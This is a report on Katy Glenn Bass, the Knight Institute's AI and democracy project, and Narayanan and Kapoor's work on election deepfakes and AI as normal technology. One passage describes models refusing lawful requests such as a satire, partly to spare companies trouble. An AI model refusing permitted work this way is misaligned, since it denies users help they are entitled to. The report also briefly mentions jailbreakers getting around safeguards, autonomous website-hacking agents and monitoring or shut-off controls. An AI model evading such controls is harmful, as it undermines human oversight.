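# Katy Glenn Bass and the Knight Institute's "AI and Democratic Freedoms" Project

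## Katy Glenn Bass's career, research on platforms and public positions

Katy Glenn Bass directs research at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, a non-profit organisation that defends freedom of speech and of the press through lawsuits, research, policy advocacy and public education. She and the philosopher Seth Lazar selected the papers for "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms", a project on how AI may affect the civil and political liberties that democracies protect and the right to stable, functioning democratic institutions. The project held a closed workshop in November 2024 and a public symposium in April 2025, and the Institute began publishing the project's essays that year.

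Glenn Bass has said a good deal in public about social media, universities and the state of American democracy, but very little about AI. Other people wrote the essays she helped to choose, so the essays are not a reliable guide to her views. The Institute also takes its own positions on AI law, which other staff members present.

### Career

Glenn Bass has a B.A. from Princeton and a law degree from Harvard, where she received the Kaufman Pro Bono Service Award, according to her official Knight First Amendment Institute biography, *Katy Glenn Bass*. She worked in human rights before moving to free speech. She worked in Harare for Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and in South Africa for the International Crisis Group, directed clinical programming at New York University's Center for Constitutional Transitions, and taught in a human rights clinic at Fordham Law School. She also co-wrote *Suppressing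 Protest*, on human rights violations in the US response to Occupy Wall Street.

In 2014, according to Madeline Senate's interview *Who Gets to Speak?* in the *Columbia Political Review*, she joined PEN America, a non-profit that defends free expression, particularly that of writers and journalists. She directed its Free Expression Research and Policy programme and supervised reports that dealt mostly with threats from the state. Their subjects were the lack of protection for national security whistleblowers, attacks on journalists covering the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and the effect of mass surveillance on online speech.

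She moved to Columbia in 2018. The Knight First Amendment Institute's announcement is undated, but it includes the news that the Columbia law professor Jamal Greene had joined "earlier this summer" as visiting scholar for the 2018–2019 academic year. Columbia and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation had set up the Institute in 2016, according to its *About the Knight Institute*. Her job was to build an interdisciplinary research programme on free expression in the digital age, which meant spending much of her time on private companies.

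### Government, platforms and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts apply it to government at every level, but it does not bind private companies. Glenn Bass told Madeline Senate that almost all communication now happens on platforms owned by companies, whose decisions have a real effect on what people can say. Because these decisions are not government actions, she said, the First Amendment "doesn't have a lot of work to do there". If Facebook deletes a user's post, the user ordinarily has no constitutional complaint against Facebook.

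In *Taking Stock of Facebook vs. Trump* (Hendrix, 2021), a joint interview with the organiser Erin Shields, Glenn Bass said that platforms have a First Amendment right to decide who can use them. She was responding to conservatives who claimed that Facebook had violated the First Amendment by excluding Donald Trump, and who she thought knew that was untrue.

The Constitution does apply when a government official threatens or pressures a company until it removes a lawful post. Lawyers call this jawboning. It was the subject of *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government for getting social media companies to take down posts about the pandemic. The deletion may look the same to the person who wrote the post, but the law treats it differently depending on who really made the decision. That can be hard to establish when an official has only criticised a company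 or asked it for something.

### The research programme and its questions about platforms

A large project at the Institute usually starts with a visiting scholar, who develops a subject with Glenn Bass and her colleagues. The result may be a series of commissioned essays, a symposium or both. The visiting scholar keeps "ultimate editorial control", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *About the Research Program*, so Glenn Bass mainly influences which questions the Institute takes up and how it brings people together to work on them. By the Institute's count, she has organised eight major symposia with its visiting scholars, and the programme has produced more than 60 original essays.

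The Knight First Amendment Institute says on its *Research* page that it offers scholars room for positions "sometimes different from our own" and that it presents its own views through its litigation and a series of Policy Papers.

Three of the programme's projects examined platforms. One of them, "Data and Democracy", run jointly with the Law and Political Economy Project, looked at how big data is changing self-government. Companies and governments now hold vast amounts of information about citizens, which can reduce a person's freedom even if nobody deletes anything they write.

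"Lies, Free Speech, and the Law", which the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier directed in 2021–2022, examined deception. The description of one of its essays, *Protecting Public Knowledge Producers* (2023), presents the problem as a search for legal cures "that would not be worse than the disease". The worry is reasonable, since American law protects most lies, and a statute that punished falsehood generally would let officials decide what is false. Deborah Pearlstein, a constitutional lawyer at Princeton, told Glenn Bass on a later Knight First Amendment Institute podcast that, with rare exceptions, people may say what they like, true or false, and that a politician at a press conference can make up almost anything. Lawyers in court are under stricter rules.

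The project "Optimizing for What? Algorithmic Amplification and Society" studied how amplification by the software that ranks and recommends posts distorts public debate, and how to reduce the harm. A platform that removes no posts can still use this software to decide which ones millions of people see.

On February 20, 2024, the Institute and Columbia's engineering school co-hosted an event that extended these concerns to generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. The programme, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024), used ChatGPT and Dall-E as examples and mentioned current predictions of a flood of disinformation and threats to free elections.

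The discussion kept returning to social media. In *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*, a report on the event for Tech Policy Press, Bernard (2024) found "surprisingly little discussion" of how generative AI in particular affects democratic debate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, and Camille François, who teaches at Columbia, both thought the most immediate danger was fake content and fake accounts overwhelming existing platforms. Others worried about who owns the models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that chatbots may seem like trustworthy friends while serving a company's profits, and he wanted a regulatory agency and publicly developed models. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford complained that the companies are secretive, and said that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, tends to push models towards the liberal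 opinions of highly educated Americans. Corporate control and secrecy had also been the complaints about Facebook, and of the two, the Institute has since gone to court over secrecy.

### What the Institute argues in its own name

The litigation concerns AB 2013, a California law. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to disclose a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop those systems, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. A federal district court refused to suspend it during the case, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

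The Knight Institute sided with California against xAI over AB 2013, although the Institute is devoted to free speech and the law compels companies to publish information. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such laws trigger First Amendment scrutiny because they regulate companies' speech, and that the outcome can depend on how strict the scrutiny is. The Knight Institute filed an amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party to the case) on July 22, 2026, and summarises it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Its lawyers ask for a relaxed standard where a law promotes the flow of accurate information about a commercial product. They think AB 2013 meets that standard because it serves the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to put an undue burden on xAI's speech.

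The argument is attractive because listeners, as well as speakers, have an interest in free expression, and people can hardly judge a system if its makers tell them nothing about it. But a government could also use a relaxed standard to harass a company it disliked with demands for paperwork, so much depends on how seriously courts take the limit on undue burdens. In this case the burden looks light, and the benefit may be modest too. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might learn a dataset's source and collection period, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had published no decision by November 28.

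How far AI counts as speech remains an open question. At a Washington panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) recorded in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that some of what developers do is expressive, but that this doesn't make all of it speech. Iorio thought the gravest danger was still officials who want to control which information and viewpoints reach people.

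The Institute's other recent stand on AI concerns federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal ones. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on AI regulation, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). By November, House leaders were reportedly thinking of reviving preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, and the White House was reportedly planning an order that would direct the Justice Department to sue states that regulate AI.

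In *Knight Institute Opposes Government's Proposal to Preempt State AI Regulations*, Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's policy director, called sweeping preemption "a shortsighted mistake with long-lasting consequences" and said it raised constitutional concerns. She did not object to federal rules as such, and asked Congress and the White House for a framework that would protect AI safety research and users' privacy, guard against hacking and misuse, and limit the government's own use of AI. Her position leaves some room to debate a narrower bargain, in which states would give up part of their power in return for real federal protections.

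President Trump issued his order the following month, aiming for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would allow preemption of state AI laws for three years (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026).

The two documents are good evidence of her employer's position, but Glenn Bass's name is on neither the preemption statement nor the brief, so they are weak evidence of her own views on AI.

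### Her own views on platforms

The interview with Hendrix took place in May 2021, a week after Facebook's Oversight Board ruled on the company's suspension of Trump. Facebook had created the board to review its content decisions, and had suspended Trump after the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no fixed length, and gave Facebook six months to settle the matter under clear rules.

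Glenn Bass thought the board was answering the wrong question. She said Facebook was trying to reduce the massive problems of its platform to a yes-or-no question about one person's account, and to make somebody else answer it. The Institute had urged the board to decline the case until Facebook had commissioned and published an independent investigation into how its design and policies might have contributed to January 6. In the interview she defended that submission and criticised the limits on the board's powers. The board could rule on individual posts and on cases that Facebook sent to it, but could not examine how the platform's algorithms spread content or how Facebook recommended groups to users. It had asked Facebook 46 questions about the Trump case, and Facebook declined to answer about seven of them in whole or in part, including questions about how its news feed had affected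 the visibility of Trump's posts.

She wanted outside researchers to have access to that information. She said board members would not understand Facebook's code if they saw it, but other people would. Facebook's terms of service forbade researchers to collect even public data automatically or to set up temporary accounts for a study, and she warned that researchers who broke the terms risked liability under the federal computer crime statute. She also said Facebook could abolish the board tomorrow and face only a day or two of bad press. But she credited the board with exposing some basic failures, such as Facebook's not having translated its rules into Punjabi.

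Shields, of the advocacy group MediaJustice, wanted Trump permanently banned and had lost all patience with the board. Glenn Bass was more interested in learning how the platform worked than in the board's decision.

In her later interview, conducted by Madeline Senate on November 14, 2025 and published in April 2026, she was wary of any simple story about technology. She said people had expected the internet to spread democracy ten or fifteen years earlier but now thought it was enabling authoritarianism, and she saw some truth in both views. She shared the concern about side effects but still greatly valued the access people had gained to information from anywhere in the world and their new ways to organise.

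Katy Glenn Bass distinguished between what platforms should do about misinformation and what they can do. She believed most users would like platforms to remove falsehoods on important matters such as vaccines, though she cited no survey for this. But there are so many posts that companies repeatedly either "overshoot" and remove material that most people would not consider false, or "undershoot" and leave users wondering why something is still there.

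Asked whether a balance was possible, she said that users can leave a platform whose moderation they dislike, as a number did after Elon Musk took over Twitter. She also saw promise in newer services such as Bluesky, where people have more say over what they see. But she conceded that "there are only so many options on social media."

The concession weakens her argument more than she allowed. Someone who leaves X also leaves the people who are there, and if the few alternatives are no better, the threat of users leaving gives a company little reason to change. Bluesky partly avoids this problem by letting its users adjust moderation without leaving, but that only helps people who are already on Bluesky. Everyone else must wait for the large companies to offer similar controls, or for a law that requires them to.

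User control is a decent remedy for people who dislike what a platform shows them, but it does little about falsehoods that harm the public. A person who filters false vaccine claims out of their own feed does not stop those claims from reaching neighbours, who may want to read them. User control also does not reveal how a recommendation system works. Her 2021 proposals, an independent investigation and data for researchers, still seem better suited to these problems, and a platform or legislature could adopt them alongside user control.

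### Democratic backsliding, and how little she has said about AI

By late 2025 her main concern was again the government. She told Madeline Senate that the United States was "clearly in a moment of backsliding", meaning that its democracy was eroding, and described an attempt to impose an authoritarian power structure on the country. Her examples were lawsuits against media companies and the withholding of federal research money from universities. She had already worked on the funding question. A notice under her byline in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Institute Update* announced a closed meeting in May 2025 on when the government may regulate speech through conditions on its grants.

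She thought universities had a strong First Amendment case and wished more of them had sued. But she granted that winning might take years, and that few universities could survive that long without the money. Mass protest and the November election results gave her hope. She wanted a future Congress to limit the government's power to make such threats.

The Knight First Amendment Institute uses similar language. Its 2026 initiative, *Reconstructing Free Expression*, starts from the premise that President Trump's government is carrying out a "full-scale assault" on First Amendment freedoms, and its closed meetings and commissioned essays are meant to inform a blueprint for reform. The research methods are familiar, but they serve a cause that the Institute has openly adopted, so its scholarship is harder to distinguish from its advocacy than in the platform projects.

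Glenn Bass and the constitutional scholar Madhav Khosla host the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 podcast *Lawyering Without Law*, a six-part series on how lawyers defend democracy or help to dismantle it. In her conversation with Pearlstein, she said that some of the most effective resistance to Trump had come from lawyers, including government lawyers who resigned. She was less hopeful that lawyers who had gone along with him would face consequences, and feared that many would find comfortable posts at prestigious institutions afterwards.

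Katy Glenn Bass has little on record about the risks of AI. When the Senate asked her about "platform algorithms and artificial intelligence", she replied about the internet and new technologies in general. She is not credited on any essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's collection of AI work. Her author page, *Katy Glenn Bass*, has one article, an interview with the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski about big data and public health. Her role in the AI work has been to organise it, help choose the project's papers and give feedback on one 2026 essay.

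Her clearest remark on the subject, which Bernard paraphrased, comes from the February 2024 symposium. She said people should not assume that generative AI is harder to work through than earlier media crises, or that society is worse equipped to deal with it. She also complained that universities tend to undervalue research across disciplines, which the subject badly needs. Her warning against assuming the worst is a much weaker claim than a forecast that things will turn out well. In it, she also treated AI as a media problem, concerning what people see and believe. She did not address AI agents, which take a series of consequential actions towards a goal with little direct human supervision, and which became a main subject of the project's essays.

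## How the AI project was framed and run, 2024–2025

The Institute's work began to cover AI agents when Seth Lazar joined. Lazar, who heads the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, was appointed Senior AI Advisor for the 2024–2025 academic year on August 2, 2024. In the announcement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024), he said that AI's effects on democracy "may far outstrip its current contribution to misinformation and polarization", because more capable and autonomous systems could spread through economic and political life. He wanted researchers to look somewhat further ahead without getting absorbed in distant risks. Jameel Jaffer, the Institute's executive director, hoped Lazar would go beyond editing a collection of papers and also contribute to its litigation and policy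 work.

### What the project set out to protect

The Knight First Amendment Institute defined the project's terms in a call for abstracts. Its definition of democratic freedoms covers stable institutions as well as liberties, so the project goes well beyond censorship. If a cyberattack wiped out the voter rolls on election day, voters would lose a democratic freedom even though no law had taken away their right to vote. Stability can also conflict with liberty, as when a ban on AI-made falsehoods before an election restricts speech but might make institutions more stable. The organisers did not say which should take priority.

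Their approach was sociotechnical AI safety, which studies the risks of advanced AI by examining people, institutions and power as well as the model. A sociotechnical researcher would want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when tested in isolation, but also who is deploying it, what people rely on it for, and whether anyone can make the company change it.

### The threats

The organisers argued that democratic freedoms depend on conditions relating to knowledge, the economy, infrastructure, institutions and culture, and that advanced AI could strain all of these conditions.

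The organisers first considered how AI might affect what people know. As misinformation and low-quality AI content pile up, people may turn to AI assistants to sort through it. If most people use the same few assistants, a fault in one misleads all its users at once, and whoever controls it can influence what they believe. The organisers called such assistants potential single points of failure and control. Competition would help, though less if rival assistants ran on the same underlying model.

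The organisers feared that the companies that own the most advanced AI systems and the computing power to run them could become so rich and powerful that elected governments would struggle to control them. They also feared economic upheaval, and conflict over resources because of AI's environmental impact.

Attackers and defenders can also both use AI to find weaknesses in the computer networks that democracies rely on. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find and fix many, but the defender can start looking before the software is in use. The organisers worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders. They cited a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues on agents that hack websites by themselves, and a 2018 article by Bruce Schneier for a more optimistic view.

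They expected AI to strengthen surveillance by both states and companies. Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff to read letters and listen to calls. Software that can do both removes much of that limit.

The last two threats concerned extremism. An AI companion, a chatbot that serves as a friend or partner, could radicalise its user. It can tailor its arguments to that person over many private conversations, where nobody else can answer back. Widespread job loss could also create a "fertile breeding ground" for extremist ideologies.

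The evidence for these threats was uneven. The organisers described the use of AI against civil liberties as already happening, but most of the other dangers were possibilities. They cited no study for either route to extremism, and the route through job loss depends both on AI putting a great many people out of work and on enough of those people turning to extremism.

The organisers had doubts of their own. They wrote that AI research might plateau, citing papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models' weaknesses in planning and reasoning, though no plateau had come by late 2026. The organisers also asked whether the concerns were overblown, either because democracies have their own ways of adjusting to rapid technological change or because the real threats to democracy lie much deeper than any new technology. On the first possibility, "AI as Normal Technology", one of the project's essays,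 later argued for treating AI as a technology that society can absorb.

The call sorted its questions into four groups. Under "aims", authors were to work out what a good society with advanced AI would look like, and how the public could help to decide. "Threats" covered the dangers above and better ways to estimate their probabilities. "Interventions" included lawsuits, civil liability, investigative journalism and market design, as well as redesigning models. Under "methods", authors were invited to criticize AI safety research, and could propose replacing sociotechnical AI safety itself.

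### Choosing the papers

Anyone could send an abstract of 500 to 1,000 words by September 20, 2024. Lazar and Glenn Bass selected the papers with help from other Institute staff and scholars, favouring those that combined disciplines. They expected to choose 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words each. The payment was $6,000 per paper, which co-authors had to share. Drafts were due on October 25, barely a month after authors learned they had been selected.

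The authors read one another's drafts before meeting in New York on November 18–19 for a closed workshop. They then revised their papers, if possible in time for peer review before the public symposium on April 10–11, 2025. They were free to publish the papers in a journal afterwards.

The competition was less open than the invitation made it seem. The call already listed twelve confirmed participants, including Lazar, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and M.H. Tessler of Google DeepMind, and at least nine of the twelve later wrote or co-wrote essays for the Institute. Inviting well-known people to a symposium is not improper, and their names may have attracted good abstracts. But the collection partly reflects a guest list drawn up before the deadline, and Lazar, who helped choose the papers, co-wrote two of the published essays.

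### The symposium

Columbia Engineering co-sponsored the symposium, which took place at Columbia and online. The aims had widened since the call, which mentioned AI's potential to support democracy in little more than a parenthetical remark. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), the official page, describes an event that would explore ways AI could support democracy as well as risks and remedies.

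Sobieski (2025) reposted the titles and descriptions of the seven panels to a civic technology mailing list. The first panel was about regulation. Democracies had nearly agreed on how to regulate narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, when ChatGPT came out. Legislators can write rules for software that screens job applicants because its purpose is clear, but a general-purpose model might both screen applicants and give medical advice.

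The panel on agents started from the claim that language models will change society more by doing the thinking for software agents than by producing content. By itself, a language model only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser or an email account, and letting it choose each step based on the result of the last. A chatbot can draft a letter to a legislator, but an agent could find hundreds of legislators, write to each in a different voice and answer their replies. Officials who could no longer tell which letters came from constituents might ignore them all. The economic effects would differ too, because an agent that finishes a job competes more directly with the worker than a program that helps with the paperwork does.

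In *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, Reisman (2025) reports that Lazar saw a use for agents in democratic deliberation but wanted them to complement existing forms of participation and procedure rather than replace them. An agent that explained a planning proposal to a resident and helped to file an objection would fit that description, but one that guessed what the resident wanted and voted accordingly would not. Kevin Feng, who co-wrote an essay on agents for the project, cautioned that AI is most useful to people who have a concrete idea of what they want, while democracy has to work when there is no concrete answer and the information is incomplete.

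Reisman, who attended, argued for personal agents that are loyal to their users and negotiate with the agents of companies and governments. These might protect people from manipulation, but they would also deepen people's dependence on assistants, which the organisers had warned about. To address this, he proposes interoperability, which would let people connect tools from different suppliers instead of being tied to one company. The proposal therefore depends on regulators, or on companies willing to make it easier for customers to leave.

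The second day's panel on free expression dealt with two pressures on speech, one of which comes from companies. Developers train models to refuse some requests and soften the answers to others, and the organisers said that some of this training was meant to protect companies from liability and embarrassment. The more people read and write through these models, the more such choices affect what they can learn and express. A model may refuse to help someone write a savage satire of a religious leader, even though the satire is legal. The organisers included the interests of jailbreakers, who word their requests to get around a model's safeguards.

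The other pressure comes from government. The organisers described "unprecedented political intervention" in the content and methods of research on AI risks. Researchers who expect to lose a grant over a topic may quietly drop it, and then the public knows less about the models, including whether their safeguards work.

Protecting speech from both pressures at once is hard. Researchers may have a First Amendment claim against an official who punishes them for their findings. Users ordinarily have no such claim against a company whose chatbot refuses a request, and a law forcing the company to answer would give the government power over what models write. Some refusals are justified. Withholding instructions for a weapon harms the user little and may save lives, while refusing the satire mainly saves the company some trouble. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company added a safeguard to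 prevent harm or to avoid trouble.

The First Amendment does not bind private universities or AI companies. Glenn Bass told Senate that private universities should still draw their rules from its principles, apply them equally to everyone and not discriminate by viewpoint. She was talking about campuses, but an AI company could adopt the same standard. Its model could not then mock one political party but refuse to mock the other. The standard would be less help in deciding which subjects are too dangerous to discuss with anyone.

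One of the remaining panels criticised purely technical safety research for misdescribing the risks and missing chances to reduce them. Narayanan had made a related complaint at the Institute's February 2024 event, according to Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI, Free Speech, Public Discourse*. He thought standardised exams were a seriously flawed way to test models, and wanted experts in each field to help evaluate them. Another panel asked whether general-purpose AI could improve online debate, which narrow AI has by most accounts made worse.

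A panel on deliberation considered whether AI could help polarised citizens to agree. Spencer Overton, a confirmed participant from George Washington University, accepted that AI may be useful for "bridging" different points of view, but Reisman reports that Overton saw moral and practical reasons to preserve some disagreement. His warning is a good one, because a system that rewards statements acceptable to everybody can easily leave out a minority's complaint, even when the minority is right.

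The closing panel discussed "transformative AI", systems that would change society far more than existing ones, and how to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The organisers thought that AI would have massive effects even if it never advanced beyond its 2025 level, and that much more powerful systems might arrive within the decade. Reisman thought no single principle had emerged to organise the field, though he hardly expected one from people in so many disciplines.

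### The keynotes

Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University gave the first day's keynote. On the second day, Erica Chenoweth spoke right after the free-expression panel. Chenoweth, a Harvard scholar of protest movements, admitted to knowing very little about AI. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) is the transcript of Chenoweth's talk.

Chenoweth discussed mass movements that try to bring down a national government or win independence. Over the last 125 years, mainly non-violent movements have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. Both kinds have become much less successful, and the success rate of non-violent movements has fallen especially fast in the last ten years. Chenoweth attributed this decline to rulers learning how movements win. Protesters need soldiers, officials and business leaders to desert the ruler, as the Serbian police did in 2000 when they pretended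 not to hear an order to fire on demonstrators. Governments now train their forces to expect appeals to defect, pay off their inner circles and split up the security services so that one defection does not spread.

Chenoweth thinks AI mainly helps rulers control information, pick out individuals for repression and divide their opponents. It can't be the main reason for the decline, much of which came before generative AI was widely available. But in the talk, Chenoweth argued against leaving the technology to governments and companies. Movements could use it to map a ruler's supporters, draft legal documents, translate, or test a plan before risking anyone's safety.

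The most impressive example dates from 2018, when a group in Russia used an algorithm to search polling-station video for odd movements at the ballot box and found hundreds of cases of people stuffing in pre-marked ballots. That was a narrow tool for a well-defined task, so it is rather weak evidence that a chatbot can coach a revolution. Chenoweth recognised that a chatbot trained on past movements would learn from a world in which their methods worked better, and that activists who typed their plans into a commercial service might expose those plans to the people they were opposing. Chenoweth wanted safer platforms and a way to find out whether the tools help at all. The work continued with a meeting in December 2025, summarised in *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Lian and Cebul, 2026).

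### From planned papers to published essays

The Knight First Amendment Institute lists about a dozen essays on the project's page, at the low end of the 12 to 16 planned. They appeared over many months. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) was published in August, and *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) followed in September.

Some of the essays on the Knight First Amendment Institute's AI page closely match the threats in the call. Daniel Susskind writes about the future of work, Rachel Kim and colleagues propose an index of power in the AI industry, and Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues study harms that build up over repeated conversations, a broader form of the worry about companions. Tessler and colleagues ask the more hopeful question of whether AI can improve deliberation. None of these essays is mainly about cyberattack or surveillance.

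None of them is mainly about model safeguards and free speech either, which is surprising for an institute devoted to the First Amendment. Its closest pieces are two blog posts. One, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues for legal and technical protection for people who test AI models, and the other, by Nadine Farid Johnson, discusses supporting independent researchers. Both proposals would help the researchers the panel discussed but would do little for an ordinary user whose chatbot won't write the satire.

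## Election deepfakes and the case for treating AI as a normal technology

The project's call for abstracts listed many threats and included the question of whether the worry was overblown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued in three pieces for the Knight Institute that people often fear the wrong things about AI and favor the wrong remedies. They wrote first about elections, then about the whole economy, and in 2026 about how far a government should go to keep dangerous AI out of circulation.

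### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this, and for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* they examined every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide.

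They sorted the cases by intent. They counted a fabricated video of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question, or a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception.

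Narayanan and Kapoor then estimated that making something similar to each deceptive item without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the most famous case, a recording in Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made it needed 20 minutes and $1. An impersonator would have charged more, but the difference was tiny compared with the $6 million fine that the consultant who ordered the call faced.

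Cruder fakes were also far more common. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real video. In the US election, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, and they are less sceptical when they find it. A partisan who wants to believe a rival is corrupt will accept a mislabelled photograph, while the rival's supporters will probably reject even a flawless video. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, so the extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. If they are right, a law against deepfakes will be much easier to achieve than reducing polarisation or reviving local journalism, but it will do much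 less good.

The theory fits propaganda better than deception about voting itself. People can believe a false claim that a polling station has moved without wanting partisan content, and the fake Biden call was meant to keep people at home rather than change their minds.

The evidence from 78 known cases is also limited. The database leaves out every fake good enough to escape notice, and probably much of what people shared in private chats. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may have many gaps, though they point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Counting cases also gives a clip that ten people saw the same weight as one that ten million saw, and it can't measure the effect on votes. The cost comparison is incomplete too, because a few hundred dollars is a small price for one fake but adds up when someone wants ten thousand different ones.

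The count is also two years old. As late as September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described the US campaign season very differently. The supply of deepfakes therefore seems to have grown well beyond what the 2024 figures describe. Most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell warned that legislators would end up "addressing yesterday's problems". The growth in supply is not yet evidence that the fakes changed anyone's vote, and according to *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer Institute publication on AI and elections, alarmist talk could itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

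### From invention to ordinary use

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, to coincide with the symposium. Its main idea is also the gap between what AI can produce and what it changes. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

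They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with new habits, laws and forms of organisation. Narayanan uses programming as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. The language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and early adopters use the editor to build simple apps.

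Each stage has its own speed limits. Inventors depend on hardware and money, and AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on the limits to invention because they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Product builders have to make a system reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because a developer can't let a car crash a million times to find out what works. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a model can't read it. Exam results are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam was weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam rewards recall in a way that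 most legal work does not.

Diffusion is slowest of all. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and workers' jobs around it, and nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows diffusion further where mistakes can kill. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

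These limits can accumulate in programming too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI tool lets a team make 280 code changes a month instead of 100. Its releases might rise only from ten to 13, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade others to use it. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and apparently modest, even though models excelled at self-contained coding problems.

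Even if real teams followed this pattern, it would support only the theory's claim that much of the gain is lost between writing the code and finishing the product, not its claim that the rest will take decades to arrive.

### Control and resilience

If change is slow, people have time to decide how much power to give AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and want to prevent that capability from turning into power. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They do not think a person should approve every action, because an overworked reviewer soon starts approving actions without checking them.

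Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended. A criminal who wants to break into a company by email might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a friendly, persuasive message. Marketers make the same requests, and nothing available to the model distinguishes the two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must lie downstream of the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

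Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as a general policy. Much of it would be worth doing whatever happens to AI, such as supporting a free press, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and helping defenders to use AI. They also favour competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They reject nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a dangerous capability, partly because it would concentrate AI in a few companies. They also argue from liberal principles that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count predictions of an AI catastrophe among those beliefs.

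The argument is narrower than its title suggests. It leaves out military AI and, as a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out, does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter more if AI is a normal technology, because people will use AI to serve their own interests.

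### Critics and replies

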